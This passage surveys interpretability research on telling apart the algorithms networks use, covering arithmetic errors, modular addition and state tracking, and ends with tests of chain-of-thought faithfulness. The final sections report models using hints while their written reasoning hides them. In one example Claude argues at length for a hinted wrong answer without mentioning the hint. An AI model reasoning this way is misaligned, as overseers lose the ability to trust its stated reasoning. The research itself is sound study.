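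This is some evidence that Pro had been mixing routes, but the new prompt also changed other things. It split the numbers into single digits, which could remove errors caused by tokenization, and it made the model write out every intermediate result. A more direct test would compare the wrong answers at different lengths. If the model switches algorithms somewhere between 20 and 40 digits, the positions of the wrong digits should change there too.

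A good fit doesn't identify the algorithm the model used, because the same formula fits both list reversal and multiplication, which need different algorithms. Raju and Netrapalli assumed that errors grow in proportion to length, but the data fit about as well if errors grow with the square root of length. In that case, the parameter *q* is larger and harder to interpret as a count of plausible mistakes.

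### Sums in an unfamiliar base

A researcher can deliberately cause errors by changing a convention so that a familiar habit gives the wrong answer. In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. The sum 27 + 62 is then 100, because 7 + 2 makes 10, and 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 makes 10 again. A model that adds in base ten out of habit will answer 89, which isn't a valid base-nine number because it contains the digit 9.

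| Procedure | 27 + 62 | 25 + 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct base-nine addition | 100 | 87 |
| Ordinary base-ten addition | 89 | 87 |
| Base-nine addition without carrying | 80 | 87 |
| Converting both numbers to base ten and leaving the sum there | 81 | 79 |
| Adding as in base ten, then converting the sum to base nine | 108 | 106 |

The sum 27 + 62 gives a different answer for each of the five procedures. The sum 25 + 62 involves no carry, so the correct procedure and the base-ten habit give the same answer. Wu, Qiu and colleagues excluded such sums in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which tested four models on 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. GPT-4 got every base-ten sum right but only 23.4% of the base-nine sums. When prompted to write out its steps, it scored 98.2% in base ten and 38.6% in base nine.

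To check whether GPT-4's errors came from misunderstanding the instruction, Wu and colleagues asked it which number comes next in base nine, and it was right 90% of the time. Base nine may also be harder than base ten because its sums have more digits on average, and the researchers accept that they can't match difficulty exactly. But without written steps, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base eight, where sums are longer still. Familiarity explains its lower score in base nine better than difficulty does, because base eight is more common in computing.

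These accuracy figures show that GPT-4's skill in base ten did not fully carry over to other bases. They don't show that it was adding in base ten when it failed. To establish that, we would need to count how many of its wrong answers were base-ten sums, like 89. By the reasoning about likelihood ratios, an answer of 89 would be strong evidence of base-ten addition, whereas 98 would match nothing in the table. Asking for written steps may also change how the model computes its answer, since it raised GPT-4's accuracy in base nine but lowered it to 60.2% in base eight.

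*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reuses Wu and colleagues' prompt on newer models and prints several responses to 66 + 50 in base seven. In one, the model repeatedly writes that it is working in base seven but answers 116, the base-ten sum. Other responses reach the correct answer, 146, either by converting the numbers to 48 and 35 in base ten, adding them to get 83, and converting back, or by adding column by column in base seven.

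*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models on base-seven and base-ten problems with numbers of one to ten digits. In its base-seven example, 5 + 6 should give 14, and the scoring rejects 11. The answer 11 doesn't show which error the model made, because a model that ignores the base and a model that adds in base ten but doesn't convert the result back both write 11. No one-digit sum can distinguish these errors, because the digits 0 to 6 have the same value in both bases. On 66 + 50, the first error gives 116 and the second gives 83.

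### Correct answers from unexpected routes

A correct answer to an arithmetic problem can come from a method that no textbook describes. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuit behind arithmetic in Llama 3 8B and three other models, using only problems that the models answered correctly. For 226 − 68, Llama writes 158, as would a child who borrows correctly.

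Nikankin and colleagues found that the model does arithmetic with what they call a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. In the MLP blocks of the later layers, individual units, called neurons, respond to simple patterns in the numbers and raise the probability of answers that fit. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. If another responds to results that end in 8, both raise the probability of 158, 168 and 178, and further neurons can make 158 the most likely of the three.

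Nikankin and colleagues examined the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, 3,200 for each arithmetic operation, and could assign 91% of them to patterns of this sort. Switching off the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. This is good evidence that the neurons contribute to the answers, although the researchers chose the categories by eye and may have missed patterns that people don't readily recognise. Nikankin and colleagues also caution that models which read one digit at a time might work differently.

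The problems Llama got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, but together those neurons pushed slightly less strongly toward the correct answer. This weaker push could lead Llama to answer 168 instead of 158, since 168 lies in the same range and ends in the same digit. That would be a one-digit error of the kind Levy and Geva counted in the same model, so their result doesn't show that Llama adds column by column. A collection of rough rules would explain it just as well, provided that some of the rules concern single digits.

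Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36 + 59 correctly but falsely explained that it had carried the 1. The correct answer couldn't show that the explanation was false, and a wrong answer might not have either. Column addition with a dropped carry gives 85, but so does Claude's actual method if its rough estimate is ten too low. A better test is 32 + 57, which is 89, because it has no carry to drop but a bad estimate can still produce 79 or 99. Column addition could also give 79 if the model misremembered 3 + 5, so a researcher would need to compare how often answers miss by ten across many sums with and without carries.

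Researchers found Claude's route by looking inside the model. The internal feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" also helps the model predict the year of a journal volume from its number. In one citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Answers to addition problems could not have shown that the model uses the same lookup for addition and for predicting years.

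### When models stop making errors

In 2023, GPT-4 made no errors on Wu and colleagues' two-digit sums in base ten, so those answers contain no error pattern that could reveal how it added. Collecting 50 errors from a model that errs once in 10,000 sums takes about 500,000 prompts.

The few errors that remain may also come from a method the model rarely uses. Suppose a model uses one method for 9,900 out of 10,000 sums and gets them all right, but uses a second method for the other 100 and gets half of them wrong. All 50 errors then reflect the second method, which produced only 1% of the answers. A researcher who generalised from these errors would be wrong about how the model computed the other 9,900 sums.

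Raju and Netrapalli's results show that models make errors again when the numbers are longer, but a model may add 60-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones. Models that reason in writing also work out much of a long sum in text, so their errors may reveal the written procedure rather than the one they use when they answer immediately.

An unfamiliar convention stops being a useful test once the model becomes familiar with it. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base nine and from 60.2% to 99.9% in base eight. The examples may have taught it a general method or one specific to that base, and correct answers in the same base can't distinguish the two. A researcher would have to repeat the test in another base.

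A change in the form of the question can have a similar effect. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) tested whether a model could reject a list of options that did not include the right one. On problems that required rounding up, such as rounding 96 ÷ 14 up to 7, the model chose correctly in 18 of 20 cases when the right answer was listed, but rejected the list in only 2 of 20 when it was missing. On unit conversions, it scored 20 out of 20 in both conditions. On other tasks of this kind, giving the model the result of the calculation largely removed the problem. If each wrong option were the answer produced by a different rival procedure, the model's choice might show which procedure it tends to use. But a model may use one procedure to judge a list of options and another to produce an answer.

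Researchers who can see a model's probabilities can look for error patterns even when all its answers are correct. A model that writes 95 for 36 + 59 may still give 85 a higher probability than 94, and the same comparison over many sums could reveal an error signature. Singh and Strouse found further evidence of regular errors in GPT-3.5's probabilities. The method requires some probability to remain on the wrong answers, and its results are as ambiguous as the errors themselves, since both a dropped carry and a low estimate would favour 85. Researchers need evidence from inside the network to distinguish two procedures that both give the right answer to every possible input, as can happen in small networks trained on modular addition.

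## Separating two algorithms that both give correct answers

Researchers study networks that reach the same correct answers with different algorithms by training small transformers on synthetic tasks, which are artificial problems with exact rules. These tasks often have more than one exact mathematical solution, so researchers can write down the competing algorithms in advance. They can also test a network on every input, examine its internal workings, and train hundreds of copies to see whether they turn out alike.

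A network that makes no mistakes has no error signature, but its outputs may still contain evidence of which algorithm it uses. It may be more confident on some inputs than on others. It also made mistakes earlier in training, and it may make them again on inputs longer than any in its training data.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With a modulus of 59, the numbers run from 0 to 58, and 40 + 30 gives 11 because 70 − 59 = 11. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions.

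In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with a modulus of 113. The network stores each number as a list of learned values called an embedding. The researchers found that the embeddings placed the numbers on circles, with the number *n* at the point (cos *wn*, sin *wn*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, *p* is the modulus, and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1, the numbers go round the circle in order, while at frequency 17, each number is 17 places further round than the one before.

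To add *a* and *b*, the network has to find the point at angle *w*(*a* + *b*). It has coordinates rather than angles, so it needs the school formulas

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

which multiply coordinates of *a* by coordinates of *b*. The network then gives each candidate answer *c* a score, called a logit, of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This is highest when *c* is the right answer. The network used five frequencies and added up their scores. A sum of five such cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, whereas removing all the others slightly improved it.

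### Averaging instead of multiplying

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this procedure the *Clock* algorithm and described an alternative, the *Pizza* algorithm. They trained one-layer transformers with a modulus of 59. In some, they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally on every input. An attention layer like this can add two embeddings but can't multiply them. These networks still learned to answer every question correctly.

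Pizza starts from the same circle but takes the average of the two points, which is the midpoint of the straight line between them. Two more school formulas give its position:

cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*) = 2 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*) = 2 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

Halving both sums puts the midpoint at

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

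The point in the large brackets is on the unit circle, so the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. This distance is 1 when *a* and *b* are the same number and almost 0 when they are on nearly opposite sides of the circle.

The midpoint's direction is half the angle the network needs, or exactly opposite when the cosine is negative. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and each answer gets two opposite slices of the disc, like slices of a pizza. To recover the full angle, the network can use the fact that |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. This doubles the angle and gives the same result on both sides of the centre. The MLP block can easily compute absolute values. The final score for *c* is then

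|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which is the Clock score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre.

The sums 15 + 15, 20 + 10 and 30 + 0 all give 30. The table compares them for a single circle of frequency 1, where the closest competing answers to 30 are 29 and 31.

| Sum | Factor | Lead of 30 over 31, Clock | Lead of 30 over 31, Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 + 15 | 1.00 | 0.0057 | 0.0057 |
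| 20 + 10 | 0.86 | 0.0057 | 0.0049 |
| 30 + 0 | 0.03 | 0.0057 | 0.00015 |

According to the formula, Pizza still gets 30 + 0 right, because 59 is odd and no two numbers are exactly opposite. But the correct answer's lead is 38 times smaller than for 15 + 15, so the network would give that answer a lower probability, and a little noise could change its output. With a modulus of 12, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, so a single circle can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10.

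### How several circles hide the weakness

The main Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied used three circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The signal almost vanishes on the frequency-17 circle when the two inputs are 26 apart, on the frequency-3 circle when they are 10 apart, and on the frequency-44 circle when they are 2 apart. For 30 + 0, the factors on the three circles are 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39. The correct answer leads by less than it does for 15 + 15, but enough signal remains for the network to get it right.

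Zhong and colleagues exposed the weakness by deleting all but one circle from the embeddings. Accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for certain differences between *a* and *b*. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, although a footnote gives 99.7% for what appear to be the same three. Their main Clock network, which had ordinary trainable attention, scored 100% with three circles, and with one circle its accuracy didn't depend on the difference between *a* and *b*.

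The Pizza network also had three extra circles, which placed pairs that were nearly opposite on the main circles close together. These extra circles helped more earlier in training. Removing one from a Pizza network partway through training reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, while removing all three from the finished network reduced it by only 0.3 points. Mistakes on nearly opposite pairs would indicate the Pizza algorithm, but a researcher would have to look for them before training ended.

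### Telling the two apart in a trained network

A measure called *distance irrelevance* uses only the logit of the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues took the standard deviation of this logit among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, averaged it over all differences, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is 0 if the logit depends only on the difference. Their Pizza network scored 0.17 and their Clock network 0.85. They consider values below 0.4 typical of Pizza and higher values typical of Clock.

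*Gradient symmetricity* compares how the logits respond to the same small change in the embedding of *a* and in that of *b*. The responses are identical if the network only adds the two embeddings, but they usually differ if it multiplies them, because the effect of changing one then depends on the value of the other. The Pizza network scored 99.37% and the Clock network 33.36%.

Zhong and colleagues also isolated each of the Pizza network's main circles and compared all its logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Even the wrong formula fitted fairly well, so a researcher who tried only Clock might have accepted it.

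Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks, varying attention between fixed and fully trainable. More trainable attention favoured Clock, and the switch from Pizza to Clock required more of it in wider networks. But a researcher can't tell from the architecture which algorithm a network has learned. After several attempts with a wide network and fully trainable attention, they obtained one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which makes it a Pizza by their definition.

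Many networks fitted neither the Clock nor the Pizza description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had embeddings that formed circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of these. A test that could only return "Clock" or "Pizza" would have mislabelled most of the networks they trained.

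### Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed the distinction itself in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, arguing that both algorithms are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the exact theorem, a whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so each frequency instead narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. The groups for several frequencies overlap only at the right answer.

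This claim is about a general plan, which McCracken and colleagues compare to a search algorithm that can be implemented with different data structures. They write that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can carry out the plan, so the two kinds of circuit can share it and still compute the answer in different ways.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, concluding that the Clock circuit, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including fixed and trainable attention, and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. The inputs to those neurons should trace a circle if attention had already added the angles, but fill a disc if it had only averaged the points. In a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had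 released, the inputs formed a disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation.

This is strong evidence against attention doing all the multiplying. It is less of a problem for Nanda and colleagues' original account, in which the attention and MLP layers compute the sum together. The disc can't be the whole explanation, because a network that only added the embeddings would have a gradient symmetricity near 100%, and Zhong and colleagues measured 33% in their Clock network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some neurons in the networks with trainable attention already respond to the sum *a* + *b* itself. They describe attention in these networks as a weak non-linearity that does a little of the multiplying.

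They retested the two 2023 measures on their own networks. Scores for fixed and trainable attention overlapped, so neither measure always separated the two designs. But on gradient symmetricity the distance between the two groups was 0.78, where 0 means identical distributions. Networks of a third design, which keeps the two embeddings separate instead of adding them, were 1.24 and 1.35 away from these groups. The researchers call the distance between fixed and trainable attention small in the text but rate it a very strong difference in the accompanying table, which is closer to the truth.

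Clock and Pizza therefore look more like two ends of a range than two separate kinds of network, and networks with trainable attention fall at various points along it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) still describes them as different algorithms, though it notes the proposed unification. Whether the distinction matters for scoring an explanation depends on how detailed the explanation is. "The network places the numbers on several circles and combines the results" is true of both, but scoring "The network multiplies the coordinates" requires a label obtained by measuring that particular network.

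The dispute also affects claims about larger models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) concludes that three pretrained language models use Clock, mainly because they represent *a* + *b* on a helix, a circle stretched out along a line. Pizza also produces a point for *a* + *b*, so finding one doesn't by itself rule Pizza out.

### Keeping track of shuffled objects

Modular addition has one step, but many tasks require a model to follow a series of changes. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements and give the order after each one. For example, if the order starts as ABC, swapping the first two objects gives BAC, and then moving the first object to the end gives ACB.

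The models learned one of two methods. In the *associative* method, the model combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. It can combine 100 rearrangements in seven rounds, far fewer than applying them one at a time would take. In the *parity-associative* method, the model first works out whether the result is an even or odd arrangement, then finds the rest of the result in a similar series of rounds.

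An arrangement's parity is even if an even number of swaps produces it from the starting order, and odd otherwise. In the example, the first action is one swap and the second amounts to two, so the result is odd and must be BAC, ACB or CBA. To find the parity after 100 actions, a model only has to count the actions that amount to an odd number of swaps. It can ignore their order, which makes parity much easier to compute than the full arrangement.

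Parity gives the second method a distinctive pattern of errors. Three objects have six arrangements, three even and three odd, so two of the five wrong answers (40%) have the same parity as the right one. A model that computed the parity correctly and then picked at random among the three arrangements with that parity would be right a third of the time, and all its wrong answers would have the correct parity. A single wrong answer with the correct parity is only 2.5 times as likely under this model as under random error, but ten in a row are about 9,500 times as likely if the errors are independent. With five objects, 59 of the 119 wrong answers (almost 50%) have the correct parity.

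Researchers can calculate the share of wrong answers that have the correct parity from the model's accuracy on the exact arrangement and its accuracy on parity. Suppose a model gives the exact arrangement for 60% of long sequences. If its errors are random, it should get the parity right 76% of the time (60% plus two-fifths of the remaining 40%). If it gets the parity right 99% of the time, then 39 of every 40 wrong answers have the correct parity.

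Li and colleagues measured accuracy on the exact arrangement and on parity for sequences of increasing length. All the models were almost perfect up to a certain length, after which accuracy fell steeply. In parity-associative models, accuracy on the exact arrangement dropped below 98% at a shorter length than accuracy on parity. In associative models, both dropped below 98% at the same length. Because both kinds of model show the steep fall, the evidence for which method a model uses is whether its two accuracies drop at different lengths.

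The same difference appeared during training. Associative models improved on parity and exact arrangements together, while parity-associative models learned parity for all 100 steps before they learned the exact arrangement. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences. After training on 25 steps, all five were perfect at that length, but only two could already handle 50 steps. Those two went on to learn the associative method, while the other three learned the parity-associative method.

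### Checking the signatures inside the model

Li and colleagues also looked for both methods in the models' internal values. Probes could read parity from the early layers of parity-associative models, but in associative models they could read it only at the last layer, if at all. Some attention heads in parity-associative models attended mostly to odd rearrangements, as counting them would require. With three objects, the highest-scoring head favoured odd rearrangements at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the highest-scoring head in an associative model.

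The intervention used two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement and so had different answers. They ran the model on one sequence while copying in internal values from the other, to see at which layers this changed the answer. In parity-associative models, copying values at the middle layers transferred part of the other sequence's answer but not its parity, as expected if the model has already computed parity and stored it elsewhere. The probe and intervention results always matched on which kind of model was being tested.

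The results count against two other methods on the list. If the models applied the rearrangements one by one, layer after layer, the length of sequence they had covered should grow at a steady rate with depth, but it grew roughly exponentially. If they computed the whole result in a fixed number of layers, they should have it ready early, and none did.

Li and colleagues stress that these signatures are necessary for each method but not sufficient. Their description of the parity-associative method doesn't specify how the model finds the rest of the arrangement, and different training runs seem to represent that part differently. There is therefore good evidence that these models worked out the parity first, but a fuller description of their method would need more evidence.

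Changing only the order of the training data sometimes changed which method a model learned. Researchers can also deliberately steer models toward either method. Training on parity alone before the full task led models to the parity-associative method, and training on artificial documents with a few recurring topics led them to the associative one. But these methods don't necessarily appear in ordinary language tasks. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that language models tracking the contents of boxes through a text don't update the overall state as they read.

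### Which separations needed internal access

| Evidence | What it separates | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Exact and parity accuracy as sequences get longer | Associative and parity-associative | Answers |
| Order in which parity and arrangements are learned | Associative and parity-associative | Answers during training |
| Distance irrelevance | Clock and Pizza | Logits |
| Accuracy after deleting circles | Clock and Pizza | Embeddings, which the researcher edits |
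| Gradient symmetricity | Clock and Pizza | Embeddings and gradients |
| Parity probes, attention heads, copied values | Associative and parity-associative | Internal values |

Outputs alone were enough to separate the two permutation methods. In their later experiments, Li and colleagues labeled models by their accuracy curves after 10,000 training steps. They could trust those labels because probes and interventions had already confirmed what the curves meant. A model that used a third method but also computed parity early would produce the same gap between the curves, and only examining its internals could reveal the different method.

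Clock and Pizza are harder to tell apart by their outputs. Measuring distance irrelevance requires the logit of the correct answer to every question, but two perfect networks differ in none of their final answers. Li and colleagues used longer sequences to make one algorithm fail, but a researcher can't ask harder questions here, because a network with a modulus of 59 has only 3,481 possible inputs and already answers them all correctly.

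## Setting two sources of an answer against each other

Two ways of computing an answer can give the same result on every ordinary question but different results when the input contains a contradiction. For example, a model that writes out its reasoning can take its final answer from the question or from the steps it has written. If a researcher alters a step so that it leads to a different answer, the final answer shows which source the model used. Similarly, if a model chooses A without a hint but switches to C when a note in the prompt names C, the switch suggests that the model used the note.

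Models seldom encounter such contradictions in normal use, so a model may react to the contradiction itself instead of computing the answer as it usually would.

### Written steps against the question

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers to evaluate expressions such as 2 × 9 − 19 modulo 97. The network writes one intermediate step, 18 − 19, and then the answer, 96, which is −1 modulo 97. If a researcher replaces the step with 30 − 19, a network that works from the written step will answer 11, while one that works from the question instead will still answer 96.

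Wang and colleagues define faithfulness in two ways. Under the consistency definition, a network is faithful if it writes the correct step and the correct answer for every question. Under the intervention definition, it must also take its answer from the step, so that changing the step to 30 − 19 leads to 11 even when the question was 2 × 9 − 19. The consistency definition can't distinguish the two networks above, because without interference both write 18 − 19 and then 96.

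Each network had three layers and trained on two million examples, some of which the researchers corrupted. In a certain share of the questions, they put a random number in place of one of the two numbers to be multiplied. In a certain share of the written steps, they replaced the first number. The answer was always correct for the original question, so a network could learn how far to trust each source.

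With clean data, a network could have predicted every answer perfectly from either the question or the written step. The networks learned to use the step, and they kept using it as the researchers corrupted more of the steps, up to a threshold that depended on how often the questions were also corrupt. Below the threshold, a network almost never kept its answer when the researchers replaced its step, and almost never reached the right answer after writing a wrong step. Above it, networks did both much more often.

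Wang and colleagues attribute the preference to simplicity, since 18 − 19 takes one operation to compute and 2 × 9 − 19 takes two. When the questions were longer, with three operations, the networks began to skip steps only after more of them were corrupt. The order of the expressions doesn't explain the preference, because networks still relied on the simpler expression when it came before the longer one.

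### How the route changed during training

How a network reached its answers could also change during training. Wang and colleagues followed one network whose training data had 1% corrupt questions and 10% corrupt steps. It first learned the format, then worked from its own written steps and got about 90% of answers right, as expected with one step in ten corrupt. By the end of training it was skipping those steps, which raised its accuracy to about 99%.

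Between those two phases, the network compared its sources. It gave the shared answer if they agreed and spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers if they didn't.

| How the network answers 2 × 9 − 19 | After the step 18 − 19 | After the step 30 − 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Works from the step | 96 | 11 |
| Compares the step with the question | 96 | Any number from 0 to 96 |
| Works from the question | 96 | 96 |

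A network that compares its sources answers 11 only about once in 97 attempts, so a single 11 is strong evidence that the network worked from the step. The answer 96 is harder to interpret in a language model, because the model may have ignored the altered step, or it may have read the step, noticed that 2 × 9 isn't 30 and corrected it. The model used the written reasoning only in the second case.

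The outcome depended on more than the amount of corruption. Networks trained on the same kind of data with different random seeds sometimes finished in different phases, and a five-layer network moved on to skipping much faster than the three-layer one.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that shortcuts in the questions encourage skipping, but their test is weak evidence for this. The questions had the form (*a* − *b*) × *c* modulo 38, with a written step *d* × *c*, and they counted as having a shortcut if *c* was 0, 2 or 19. When *c* is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the other numbers are, and a network that multiplies *d* by *c* also gets 0, so replacing *d* can't show whether the network used it. If the three values of *c* are equally common, a network that always uses the written step would keep its answer after about 52% of replacements.

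### Multi-step sums in language models

Wang and colleagues' networks learned only this task. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested nine open language models on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Three examples in the prompt showed the models how to write out the steps, which for this problem are B = 5, A = 1 + 5 and A = 6.

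Kudo and colleagues trained probes to find when each value became readable inside the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, before the model began writing, probes read B correctly in 50.5% of problems and A in 17.9%. Once it was writing, they could read both in every problem. The other eight models showed the same pattern. When a problem contained a third equation that the answer didn't need, probes read its value in at most 44% of problems, which suggests the model didn't work it out.

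The researchers then copied some of a model's internal values from a run on a problem whose answer was 7 into a run on a problem whose answer was 6. This could change the final answer when the values came from the written steps, but not when they came from the question. Values from the last few steps had the most influence.

This is good evidence that the models took their answers from the written steps. The evidence comes from problems in which the last step leaves only a sum like 1 + 5, so using that step is much easier than starting again from the question. A model that can solve the whole problem without writing out steps may be less likely to use the ones it has written.

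### Where the chain states its answer

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found that inserting errors into ordinary chains of thought can measure something other than whether the model uses its reasoning. Its main tests used GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose worked solutions end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24".

Garcia divided the solutions into thirds and corrupted one third at a time, for example by adding one to each number or changing a plus to a minus. When Qwen 2.5-3B had to answer from the altered solutions, corrupting the last third cut its accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. The last third includes the sentence that states the answer, which the corruption also changed. After Garcia removed that sentence, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, so the larger drop doesn't show that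 the important computation happens near the end.

Another experiment varied the reasoning and the final sentence separately. The table gives the share of problems that Qwen 2.5-3B answered correctly.

| Reasoning | Correct final sentence | Wrong final sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong | 95% | 2% |

The model was right far more often when the reasoning was bad and the final sentence was correct than when the reasoning was good and the final sentence was wrong. In most cases it seems to have copied the stated answer. Wang and colleagues' task avoids this flaw because the altered step, 30 − 19, doesn't contain the number 11, so the model has to do the subtraction to get it.

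Writing out the reasoning did help the model reach an answer. Garcia also let Qwen 2.5-3B write its own solutions to 200 problems and stopped it after each step to ask for the answer. It was right on 1.5% of problems before writing anything, 14% after two steps, 27% after three and 56% after the full solution. A test that starts from a finished solution can miss this benefit if the model can copy the answer from that solution.

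Larger models generally copied the final sentence less often. When the reasoning was correct but the final sentence was wrong, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. However, the 7B model was tested on a version of the problems with a more forceful final sentence. On the version used for the 32B model, it gave the wrong answer 59% of the time. The newer Qwen3-14B still followed the wrong sentence 48% of the time.

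Garcia recommends three checks for anyone who runs such a test:

- Ask the question without any written reasoning, to confirm that the model does worse without it.
- Find out where the reasoning states the final answer, remove that statement and run the test again.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

Even removing a sentence takes care, because the text that replaces it can change the answers. Garcia at first replaced the sentence with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", and Qwen 2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers. A more neutral replacement largely solved that problem, though accuracy was still much lower than with the original solutions.

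These checks also matter for claims about newer models. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini inserted errors into the reasoning of eleven leading models, and the answer stayed the same in about a fifth of trials. Saffarini takes this as a sign that the reasoning did not determine the answer. But a model could also keep its answer by correcting the error or by copying the answer from a later, unaltered sentence.

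### A hint against the model's own solution

In a hint test, the researcher asks a multiple-choice question without a hint, then asks it again with a hint that names a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Hints that point to a wrong answer work best, because a model is less likely to give a particular wrong answer without the hint.

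In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests on two models that reason in writing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Some hints were statements that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, and others were answers placed in what looked like the question's metadata. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

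The researchers also trained Claude on questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded it for choosing that answer. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of its chains of thought. In one example, the question is which of four things increases cancer risk, and the hint points to fish. Claude argues at length for fish and never mentions the hint.

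Some switches would have happened without any hint, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose a model chooses A on 100 questions, and the researcher then adds a hint for C. The model moves to C on 30 questions and to B or D on 10. The hint can't explain the moves to B and D, so chance seems to produce about five moves to each option, which leaves about 25 moves to C that the hint caused. If 10 chains of thought mention the hint, the corrected rate is 10 out of 25, or 40%, instead of 10 out of 30, or 33%.

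This correction assumes that chance moves are spread evenly over the other options, which is doubtful because a model may already have ruled out two of them. The assumption is worst when the hint is correct, as some of Anthropic's were, because a model that tries again tends to move to the right answer. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same questions twice without any hint. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. A model that solves the problem on its second attempt without using the hint has no reason to mention it, but an uncorrected test would count its chain of thought as unfaithful.

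### Clues that take work to understand

Anthropic's hints gave the answer directly, so a model could use them without writing anything. METR wanted to know what happens when a hint takes work to use. One of its clues looked like a record of a code change and gave the expected answer as the number of characters in a piece of Latin text plus 4,002. The text has 54 characters, so the clue points to 4,056.

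To make lucky guesses unlikely, METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult math problems whose answers were whole numbers. It kept only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue. If the model then answered correctly with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

METR also tested whether each model needed to write out its reasoning to understand each kind of clue. It showed the model 100 variations of the clue, each by itself, and told it to answer immediately. If the model was right no more than 1% of the time, METR counted the clue as requiring written reasoning. It discarded clues that the model couldn't reliably solve even when allowed to write.

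METR collected 21,272 chains of thought in which a model had used a clue that it had to work out in writing. It found only three that plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, because a chain could pass by doing the clue's arithmetic while attributing the numbers to a dream. When METR required the chain to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

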